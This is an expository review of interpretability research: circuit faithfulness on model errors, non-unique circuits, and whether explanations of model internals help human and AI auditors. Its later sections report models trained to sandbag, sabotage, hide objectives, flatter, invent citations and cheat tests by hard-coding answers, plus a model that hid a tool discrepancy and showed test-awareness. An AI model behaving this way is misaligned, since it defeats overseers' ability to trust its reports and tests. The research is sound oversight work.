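Experts aren't always good judges of whether an explanation is too short for them. Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil tested this in *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) using Rozenblit and Keil's method, in which people rate their understanding before and after writing an explanation. People with more education judged themselves fairly accurately on familiar everyday topics, but they overestimated how much they could explain about the subject they had studied at college. Fisher and Keil's explanation is that people remember they once understood something but don't notice how much detail they have forgotten.

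Chunking may make this easier. A label takes up little room in memory and still feels familiar after someone can no longer explain what it stands for. On Wilkenfeld's definition, that person has lost some of their understanding, because they can't rebuild the details from the short description. Specialists who use their knowledge every day may forget less than people with an old degree. Still, we should probably test a researcher who recognizes the term "induction head" the same way we would test a newcomer, by having them predict what the model does with Harlow's next invoice.

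### How background changes the reading of AI explanations

Data scientists have misread explanations that other specialists designed for them. In a 2020 study of data scientists, Kaur and colleagues found that people typically did not use interpretability tools as the designers intended, according to a summary by Mueller and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign that people need to explain systems to themselves, not just receive explanations. It could equally mean that technical training makes people confident enough to use a chart before checking what it shows.

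In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared 96 American students taking a university course in AI with 83 people recruited online who knew nothing about AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education. Everyone watched videos of three robots that crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they "thought out loud". The first gave reasons in plain language, the second just announced each move, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers.

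The numbers were the robot's estimates of how much reward each possible move would lead to, and it always made the move with the highest number. Someone who knew this could predict the next move, but wouldn't learn why one move was better than another. The researchers didn't tell anyone what the numbers meant.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they were. Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons, and they differed mainly over the one that announced its moves and the one with numbers. Overall, the odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were about twice as high among AI students as in the other group. The students found this robot less understandable than the one that announced its moves, but more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to find faults, even though they couldn't say what the numbers were.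 A few students guessed correctly what they were.

The people without an AI background generally preferred the robot that announced its moves, because they could check that it was doing what it said. But they didn't clearly rate any of the three robots as more intelligent than the others, and some were impressed by the numbers because they couldn't understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the robot's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

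Some people in both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, although the AI students' reason sounded more credible. Technical readers may therefore need just as much protection from misleading explanations. But Ehsan and colleagues measured only what people thought of the robots, not whether the students could use the numbers to find a fault. Some students might have managed this if the researchers had labelled the numbers. The students were also beginners in AI compared with working engineers, and the robots' software was far simpler than a current language model.

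Ehsan and colleagues describe earlier fieldwork in a company where business analysts took a model's accuracy score as a judgement of whether the model was good or bad, while data scientists took it as information about the kinds of errors the model made. An analyst who reads "90% accurate" might approve a model that a data scientist would want to examine further, and neither would realise that they had read the figure differently.

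Readers' needs can also change from moment to moment. Mueller and colleagues describe Alam's research on medical diagnosis, in which physicians used different kinds of explanation at different stages. When people used a simulated diagnostic AI, explanations affected their trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or its diagnosis was changing. Written reasons, which physicians often gave, did not make users of the simulated system more satisfied. Experts may therefore misjudge what other readers want if they write the kind of explanation they would give each other.

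### Knowledge of the subject, of machine learning and of the model

"Expert" can mean someone who knows the subject a model is used for, someone who knows how such models work in general, or someone who knows the particular model. In the invoice example, an accountant may know that Harlow sells both furniture and repairs, so its invoices shouldn't all have the same code. A machine-learning specialist knows what an induction head does. An engineer who maintains this model may know that it sees only the last 50 invoices, so it has nothing to copy for a supplier who bills once a year. Each could spot a fault that the other two would miss.

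The people who oversee AI in daily use are usually experts in the subject, such as loan officers or doctors, and few of them have studied machine learning. Subject knowledge is what people needed to see that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was overpriced. An explanation for these experts should describe the model's behaviour in terms of their own work, because they could not check a label from circuit research against what they know.

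The staff who decide whether to release a model are more likely to know machine learning and the model, but they can't be experts in every subject that people will use it for. An outside auditor will often know machine learning well but know little about the particular model. The students in Ehsan and colleagues' study were in roughly this position. They knew something about AI but nothing about the robot, and they read more meaning into its numbers than the numbers had.

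Knowledge of the particular model may be the easiest of the three to acquire. Most of the "experts" in research on expertise reversal had learned one narrow kind of task, and some had needed only a few weeks of training. Kalyuga remarks that by this standard even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. An overseer who works with one model every day could probably learn its main patterns in a similar time, if someone showed them its mistakes as well as its successes. An explanation that suited them in the first week might be too long by the third month, and they would have to start again when the company replaced the model.

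## Whether minimal circuits contain what an overseer needs

Someone can understand a small circuit completely and still know little about the model. Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it preserves a behaviour they want to explain, which is nearly always something the model does correctly, but an overseer mostly needs to know about failures. Recent studies have tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes and whether a second search would find the same circuit.

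### Circuits on questions the model gets wrong

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) separated the questions a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. For each group, they counted how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model. If the model is wrong and the circuit is right, the circuit fails the test.

In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 Small chooses between two names. It chose the wrong one for 884 of 100,000 sentences. The researchers tested Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit and circuits from three automated methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. They replaced the parts outside each circuit with average values, values from a similar sentence that has three different names, or constants fitted to keep the output close to the model's. The table shows the percentage of each circuit's answers that matched the model's, first when the model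 was right and then when it was wrong.

| Circuit | Average values | Another sentence's values | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 99.5 / 15.2 | 91.2 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 10.0 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3 / 11.8 | 91.5 / 24.8 | 99.7 / 8.1 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1 / 41.7 | 97.8 / 51.4 | 99.8 / 44.0 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3 / 11.4 | 93.7 / 17.6 | 99.2 / 15.2 |

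Picking a name at random would match half of the model's wrong answers. Most of these circuits matched far fewer, because they usually gave the right name where the model gave the wrong one. The standard average score doesn't reveal this. With average values, the 26-head circuit reached 96% of the model's performance.

A rule that always picks the name that occurs only once would match GPT-2 Small on 99.1% of these sentences, while the 26-head circuit matches it on about 98.8%. So high overall agreement doesn't show whether an account describes how the model does the task or only how to do it correctly.

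The results on other tasks were more mixed. A small four-layer model got 35% of the test questions wrong when predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. With average values, a hand-built circuit of eight heads matched 77% of the model's correct answers and 36% of its wrong ones, but an EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections matched 66% of the correct answers and 69% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested subtraction and school science questions on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using circuits of many sizes. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Google's Gemma 2 matched 80% of the model's correct answers and 54% of its wrong ones.

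Models often make mistakes when they favour an answer only narrowly, and a small disturbance can then change the answer. To allow for this, the researchers compared errors with correct answers favoured by equally narrow margins. For a circuit with 2% of the connections in Meta's Llama 3.1, agreement on correct answers to the harder science questions fell from 80% to 47%, below the 55% for errors. On the indirect-object task, the gap hardly changed, with the 26-head circuit agreeing with the model on 95% of correct answers and 15% of errors. So the problem isn't universal, but it is severe on the task that circuit researchers have studied most.

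### How pruning discards the causes of failure

Suppose the main parts of a network give the right answer a 3-point lead on every question. Another part pushes 4 points towards the wrong answer on one question in 100 and does nothing on the rest, so the network gets that one question wrong. Removing this part raises the average lead from 2.96 to 3 points, a change of just over 1%, so a search that keeps only parts with a large average effect would discard it. The remaining circuit is always right, and an overseer who studied only that circuit would have no reason to expect the network to fail.

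The automated methods in the table scored circuits on how well they matched the model's full output, including its errors, not on whether they gave right answers. But they averaged the scores over examples of which only 1% were errors. The rarity of errors can't be the only reason circuits fail to reproduce them, because 38% of the examples used to find the Gemma circuits were errors. In a separate ACDC search on the indirect-object task, giving errors half the total weight raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9% to 37% but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 99% to 91%.

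Restoring omitted parts worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add to the 26-head circuit at particular positions in the sentence, and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new sentences, the model made 225 errors. The additions raised the circuit's agreement with the model on those errors from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a similar structure never raised agreement on errors above 41%.

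The researchers also learned from the added heads that the object in a sentence can affect which name the model picks. In one sentence, Courtney gives a bone to somebody, and the model wrongly continues with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Replacing what the added heads read from the word for the object with what they would have read from "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. A reader who knew only the short rule of finding the names and dropping the repeated one would not expect this. The researchers don't know which feature of the object matters, and their enlarged circuit has more than three times as many parts as the original.

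### Scores that depend on the ablation

Wang and colleagues obtained their circuit's score of 87% by replacing the outputs of whole attention heads with averages at certain positions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable choices. When they replaced individual connections instead, the typical score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Some other combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

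A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after comparing it with the full model. Suppose a model favours the right name by 4 points in one sentence and 1 in another, and a circuit favours it by 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100%. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that scoring each sentence first gave substantially higher scores for the indirect-object circuit.

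The type of ablation also affects which parts a circuit must include. Replacing a part with zeros removes everything it contributes, while replacing it with an average removes only what varies between sentences. Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit tested with zeros has to include the parts that make the model produce a name at all, whereas a circuit tested with averages does not.

Readers can easily misread an ablation result if they don't know which kind of ablation the researchers used. Yavuz (2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*) selected 12 neurons that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut a small model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect either. The neurons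 supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all of these questions, rather than storing the answer to any one of them.

### Two circuits for the same behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the test, even when researchers agree on which ablation to use. In an invented example, a network checks invoices that need two signatures and flags any invoice with exactly one. Each of its four internal units adds to or subtracts from a score when that unit's condition holds.

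| Unit | Condition | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | At least one signature | +1 |
| A2 | Both signatures | −1 |
| B1 | Only the first signature | +1 |
| B2 | Only the second signature | +1 |

The network flags an invoice if the score is above 0.5. Circuit A, made up of units A1 and A2, reproduces every output by itself, and so does circuit B, made up of units B1 and B2. Both circuits are minimal because neither works with a unit missing, and they have no units in common.

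Someone who has read about either circuit can predict what the network does with any invoice, but not what happens when a unit fails. A2 is the only unit whose failure on its own changes any output, because without it the network wrongly flags invoices with both signatures. Circuit B is minimal and perfectly faithful, but it leaves out A2. Circuit A includes A2, but its readers would wrongly expect a failure of A1 to stop the flags. If the company switched off either circuit to stop the flags, the other would keep producing them.

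In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a real network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the same logical rule. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the outputs perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, which assign different logical operations to the neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that some non-uniqueness is trivial, since adding a part that doesn't affect the output creates a different circuit. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow the choice to one.

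The same thing happens in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits by penalising the reuse of connections. They found two circuits for the indirect-object task that both favoured the right name every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. Even in 20 searches without the penalty, only 20 connections appeared in every circuit, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one. The researchers scored these circuits on getting the right name, so we can't tell from the results whether any of them would reproduce the model's errors.

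Minimal circuits may be non-unique more often when a model is unsure. Yavuz studied questions that take two steps, such as naming the villain in the film whose hero is Simba. In 28 cases across three small models, changing 12 neurons made the model favour the answer to the first step. In 17 of these, two non-overlapping subsets could each do this alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming.

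Chen and colleagues still regard each circuit as a real part of how the model works, but not as the only mechanism. A reader can infer that the circuit's parts are enough to produce the behaviour under the test conditions. Further experiments would be needed to show that the model can't do without them, or that switching them off would stop the behaviour.

### How much circuits vary

A search can also return different circuits because the data are noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran the same search on 100 resampled versions of a dataset. They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. Across three models and three tasks, the overlap averaged 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest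 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. On one task in a Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit that had an overlap of 0.09 with the most typical circuit. But many circuits in this study reproduced the model's behavior poorly. On the indirect-object task, the outputs of the circuits for the same Llama model differed from the model's own on at least 69% of inputs. Their instability is therefore weaker evidence that circuits that pass the usual tests are unstable too. Méloux and colleagues also note that more data or better methods could reduce some of the instability, but that non-uniqueness would remain even with unlimited data.

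The method of comparing circuits also affects the result. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from a sparse one, in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap between the ten most connected attention heads in each circuit was 0.67, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads were tied, and the software had chosen among them in numerical order. When the researchers broke the ties at random, the overlap for the same circuits fell to 0.03. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.16, about what chance would produce.

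Some of Sheng and Fu's results were more stable. They ranked several training methods by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or represented attention differently. In a sparse model, they ablated the parts of the multi-rule proof circuits that weren't in the circuits for the single rules. Accuracy on multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. They recommend that researchers report which kind of circuit they extracted, how they selected it and broke ties, and how much overlap to expect by chance.

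These differences can change what an auditor would report. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) wrote a fixed procedure that turns a circuit into a statement for the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and applied it to indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 Small, found with thousands of combinations of published settings. Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the statements attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones. When the circuits were the same size and the statements mentioned only the layers, the statements still differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

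GPT-2 Small is not a high-risk system, and over half of the combinations produced no circuit. Few overseers would act differently if they learned which layers are involved. But if two auditors contradict each other on something this basic, an overseer has less reason to trust their other claims about the model's internals.

### Whether better circuits would solve the problem

Defenders of circuits can reply that current methods are at fault. Larger circuits do help. The EAP-IG circuit for the indirect-object task, which has about a fifth of the model's connections, reproduces more of the model's errors than the smaller automated circuits do, but still only about half at best. The 63 chosen additions worked better, which suggests that testing circuits on errors is more useful than just enlarging them. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on correct and wrong answers separately,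 at several circuit sizes.

Better ways of scoring connections may also make circuits more stable. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a scoring method that gave equal or higher overlap between circuits found from resampled data. They also argue that extremely bad faithfulness scores on single sentences are mostly harmless. The score divides the circuit's effect by the model's, so if the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.06, the circuit scores 600% even though the outputs are almost the same.

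Wu and colleagues think that a single circuit covering every way of phrasing a task may be unattainable. On a task about matching verbs to nouns, GPT-2 Small used almost entirely different circuits for two groups of sentence patterns. The sparse models trained by Gao and colleagues also used different circuits for different phrasings. Méloux and colleagues found an average circuit overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, but they didn't paraphrase the verb task.

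Another reply is that circuits with different parts may carry out the same computation. Mahale cites Bayat Makou and colleagues, who found this when they varied the inputs. But the behaviour of Mahale's own circuits agreed barely more than chance, so they weren't one mechanism in different places. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) accepts that non-uniqueness is an open problem, though it also mentions growing evidence that models reuse parts of circuits across tasks.

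Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control a model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but lead to the same predictions. Every useful explanation leaves something out, so a missing part is a fault only if someone needs to know about it.

### Omissions that matter for oversight

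An overseer deciding whether to release a model most needs to know what causes its errors. For example, someone who knew that the object in a sentence can change which name GPT-2 Small picks could test the model with many more objects. If the public will use the model, the overseer also needs to know whether the circuit applies to phrasings the researchers didn't try.

Backup and alternative circuits matter if the overseer wants to switch off a behaviour or monitor it. In the invoice example, if circuit B failed, an alarm attached to it would stay silent while circuit A kept flagging invoices. An overseer can usually do without the parts that handle grammar or make the model produce a name, unless the model has started to fail at those things.

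A circuit that doesn't reproduce a model's errors can help people catch them. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the 26-head circuit and the whole model would disagree on about 1,250 of the 100,000 sentences. The model got about 750 of these wrong, which is 85% of all its errors, so a company could have a person check the disagreements. The simple rule about repeated names would work even better, but most real tasks have no such rule. On the harder science questions, the same check with the small Gemma circuit would catch only 46% of the errors and also flag 20% of the correct answers. An overseer who wants to know why the model makes these errors would still need the parts that pruning removed.

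## Whether explanations of a model's internals improve audits and release decisions

In an audit, people examine a model for faults, often before someone decides whether to release it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now want interpretability to help with this work. If it does, auditors who can see explanations of a model's internals should find more faults, or find them sooner. Very few studies have tested this with people. In most recent experiments, the auditor is an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools.

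### Tests on people

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool to examine what happens inside a model when it makes mistakes. The model sorts news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Their sparse autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which 8 are active for each token. That is too many features to look through, so the tool ranks them. A user can ask, for example, which features are most closely tied to science articles that the model labelled as business.

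Five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability each explored the model for 30 minutes and then discussed the tool. They liked it and rated its usability 79 out of 100 on average. But the study had no comparison group without the tool, and the researchers collected opinions instead of scoring whether anyone had found the real cause of an error. The students also didn't run such models for a living.

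The students' complaints are more informative than their ratings. For each feature, the tool showed only a few words around the token that activated it. Without the rest of the article, some students who found features linked to many errors couldn't tell whether the model or the article's topic label was wrong. Copying a snippet into the tool's test box could also give a different result from the full article, because the missing words had influenced the feature.

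A short label for a feature can mislead. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Space Shuttle, but it also responded more weakly to the word "shuttled" in a passage unrelated to space. An auditor who knew it as the Space Shuttle feature would misread those weaker responses.

A short search of papers from 2025 onwards found no trial that compares people who have a feature or circuit explanation with people who don't, and no controlled trial of circuit length. The experiments with rule lists and price formulas are therefore still the best evidence on how length affects what people can do with an explanation, although both are much simpler than a circuit.

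### Four tests for an explanation

Barez and colleagues recommend four tests that such a trial could use. In the prediction test, which is simulation, people predict the model's outputs. In the identification test, people try to name the cause of wrong outputs, and researchers record their accuracy and how long they take. Both tests compare people who have the explanation with people who don't. In the intervention test, people propose fixes based on the explanation, and researchers check how often the fixes work. In the agreement test, several people independently describe the same thing, such as what a feature responds to, and researchers compare their descriptions with each other and with one written by a machine.

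An explanation could pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone who has studied the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small would probably predict the model's output well on ordinary sentences, because the model nearly always gives the right name. But they would struggle to identify the cause of an error, since Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit fails to reproduce most of the model's errors.

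Agreement is easy to overestimate. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring it with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two auditors each mark 10 of 100 features as relevant to safety, and 3 of these are the same. They agree on 86 features, counting the 83 that neither marked. But they would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only about 0.22. Two auditors can also agree on an account that is wrong, so of the four tests this one is the least useful to an overseer.

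Barez and colleagues warn that studies with people are slow, expensive and subjective, and that participants' expertise can distort the results. Researchers also have no theoretical basis for deciding what score counts as success. A method can do well on one kind of task, such as recalling facts, and badly on another, such as reasoning.

Identification and intervention are fairly close to what auditors do. The main difference is that the researcher gives people an error to explain, whereas an auditor first has to find one.

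### Teams looking for hidden behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic had four teams look for a hidden objective that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The objective was to exploit the known mistakes of reward models, which score outputs during training. This led to dozens of odd behaviors, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

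*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some interpretability tools could lead an auditor to the answer in earlier experiments with this game, but they did so by helping trace the odd habits back to the training data. Tracing habits to data is less useful when the relevant data are very rary or when no particular data are responsible. Four teams are also too few to show how much any one tool contributed.

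Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set auditors a harder problem. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging (doing worse on a test than they could), and had to say which ones. After 160 person-hours they had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and flagged all three harmless ones. They wrote that the model they had missed was the only one that should be deployed. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the two and a half that tossing a coin would get right on average.

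During the first phase, the auditors had simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's activations. Relying on these would have led to somewhat better answers, but the auditors didn't trust them enough, and the results were hard to interpret. The auditors did not use sparse autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken too long.

Researchers who already knew the answers later tried sparse autoencoders on the two sandbagging models. They found some features that might have looked suspicious, including ones related to hedging and programming errors. But in the ordinary model that both were made from, a feature for refusing requests was also prominent during the tests, and auditors could have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues disagreed about how much the features would have helped. They also point out that success by people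 who know the answer is weak evidence that the auditors would have succeeded.

Auditors do better when a model doesn't hide its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of two harmless ones. With so few teams and models, these exercises give some idea of what an audit can find, but they can't show how much an explanation of the model's internals adds.

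### From activation to text and back

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, gives auditors paragraphs to read, whereas sparse autoencoders give them a long list of features to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from three copies of the model they want to study.

The original copy reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token and one layer. They insert h into the prompt of a second copy, the verbaliser, in the place where a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a description z, which can be up to about 500 tokens long. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only this description and has to produce the original activation. Training repeats this for a large number of activations and minimises the average of

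‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which means adjusting its weights to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. In the versions for openly available models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to good reconstructions.

At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. In later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing fairly close to its style after this first stage. The score is the share of the variation in activations that the two copies recover, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.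 Training on summaries reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

This is similar to the two-part code with a cap on the length of the explanation, so training can only reduce the errors. But the receiver, here the reconstructor, is an entire language model whose size doesn't count towards the length. A description that is enough for the reconstructor may therefore not be enough for a person.

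The researchers tested whether the descriptions reflect anything the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written anything. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words to a mouse and matching words throughout the description, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were garbled.

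### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these descriptions in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation where it switched to Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found such examples when they looked for them.

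In another case, the model had worked out that the answer to a sum was 491, but a calculation tool the researchers had rigged returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, also indicated that the model relied mainly on its earlier answer.

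The descriptions also contained signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, even when it never wrote this. This matters for a release decision because a model might behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test. When Anthropic tested whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, it found such signs 16% of the time, although the model never wrote that it was being tested. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% for conversations with real users.

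These percentages are useful mainly for comparing one test with another. The researchers read descriptions for 50 randomly chosen tokens in each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. On a simulated blackmail scenario, this method found fewer references to a test than the model's written reasoning contained, apparently because the sample rarely included tokens from the few relevant sentences. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the percentage on most tests and raised it on none, as expected if the descriptions reflect something real.

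The language case is probably the best example of an explanation of a model's internals helping staff with an actual audit. But nobody gave the same problem to investigators without the descriptions, so we don't know how long they would have taken or whether the decision to release the model would have been different.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with AI agents as the auditors. The agents investigated a model with the same hidden objective as in the 2025 exercise, without access to its training data. They found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts when they could read the descriptions, and in less than 3% when they couldn't, even with other interpretability tools. When agents could search the part of the training data that described the objective, searching alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions mainly helped agents connect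 the model's odd habits to a common cause, and didn't help them find significantly more of those habits.

A success rate of 13% is a large improvement on 3%, but it still leaves people with a lot of work. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would find the objective would be about 75% (1 − 0.87¹⁰), compared with 26% at a success rate of 3%. But on average only one or two of the ten reports would be right, and someone would have to work out which.

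### Where the text goes wrong

The descriptions often contain false details. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims, such as what a text is about, are more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to verify individual claims. Auditors can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was "thinking".

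More training may not solve this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the quality of the writing declined. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting what a model would do. The two teams studied different models, which may explain the disagreement. Lek and colleagues reduced the problem by training the verbaliser to describe the whole range of activations that fit a text instead of a single activation.

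A description can also score well without telling an auditor much. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that reads the activations at 12 neighbouring tokens. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description still scored 0.64, while the full system scored about 0.8. A verbaliser may therefore be able to get much of the score by repeating text the auditor can already read. According to the paper, this isn't a major problem at present, because the descriptions still did well on its other tests.

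Training also never requires a description to rule out alternatives, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. "The model suspects a test" and "this passage resembles a test" might lead to equally good reconstructions, but an auditor would draw different conclusions from them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related distinction in its title. A description could be specific enough to recover an activation without explaining what the model does with it.

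These texts are therefore readable, but they are not minimal mechanisms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a black box because nobody can tell which part of an activation led it to write a particular sentence, and it could add its own inferences. It also describes what an activation contains at one point, not the steps the model takes to reach an answer. A circuit is much better in this respect because researchers can test it with ablation.

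The texts are also long. At 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens. No auditor would read that much, so people read samples, or have a language model search and summarise the rest.

### When the reader is an AI agent

Agents can do some of the work of explaining circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small circuits, with 163 parts in total, whose workings were already known. For each part, an agent observed its activity, proposed what the part does, and wrote code to test the idea by changing that activity. If the test contradicted the idea, the agent tried another one.

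The best agent chose the correct label from a set of five for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Another agent correctly described the task of 83% of the circuits. Agents did worse at describing individual parts in writing, where the best agent scored 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger agents usually started with reasonable ideas and failed when they tried to check them, because the test was incomplete or the code didn't run.

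These circuits averaged only two parts and had at most ten. The better of two agents correctly explained 8 of 10 parts in a real circuit that adds three numbers in a language model with 8 billion parameters. Khan and colleagues compared the agents' explanations with known answers but did not test whether people could use the explanations.

Explanations intended for people are also being tested on language models instead. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, rebuilt a detector of AI-written text from labelled features, so that a teacher or reviewer could see why it had flagged a document. They kept only features whose labels a language model could use to predict fairly well how strongly each document would activate them. On one set of unfamiliar texts, with every detector set to wrongly flag 5% of human writing, the rebuilt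 detector caught 64.5% of the AI-written texts and the original caught 74.9%. A third detector, built from features of the language model before it was trained as a detector, caught 84.4%, but it did clearly worse than the original on texts like those used in training. Detectors of this kind seem promising, but labels that help a language model predict activations may not help a teacher settle a dispute over an essay.

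AuditBench is the broadest comparison of tools that AI agents use to audit models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

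Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% without using the target model's internals, by having a second language model write many openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall. Tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

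Sparse autoencoder features did help in particular cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the features, which pointed it towards regulation. With several other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts.

In other cases, the features revealed relevant information that the agent didn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Similarly, people who saw the apartment price formula missed the inflated price.

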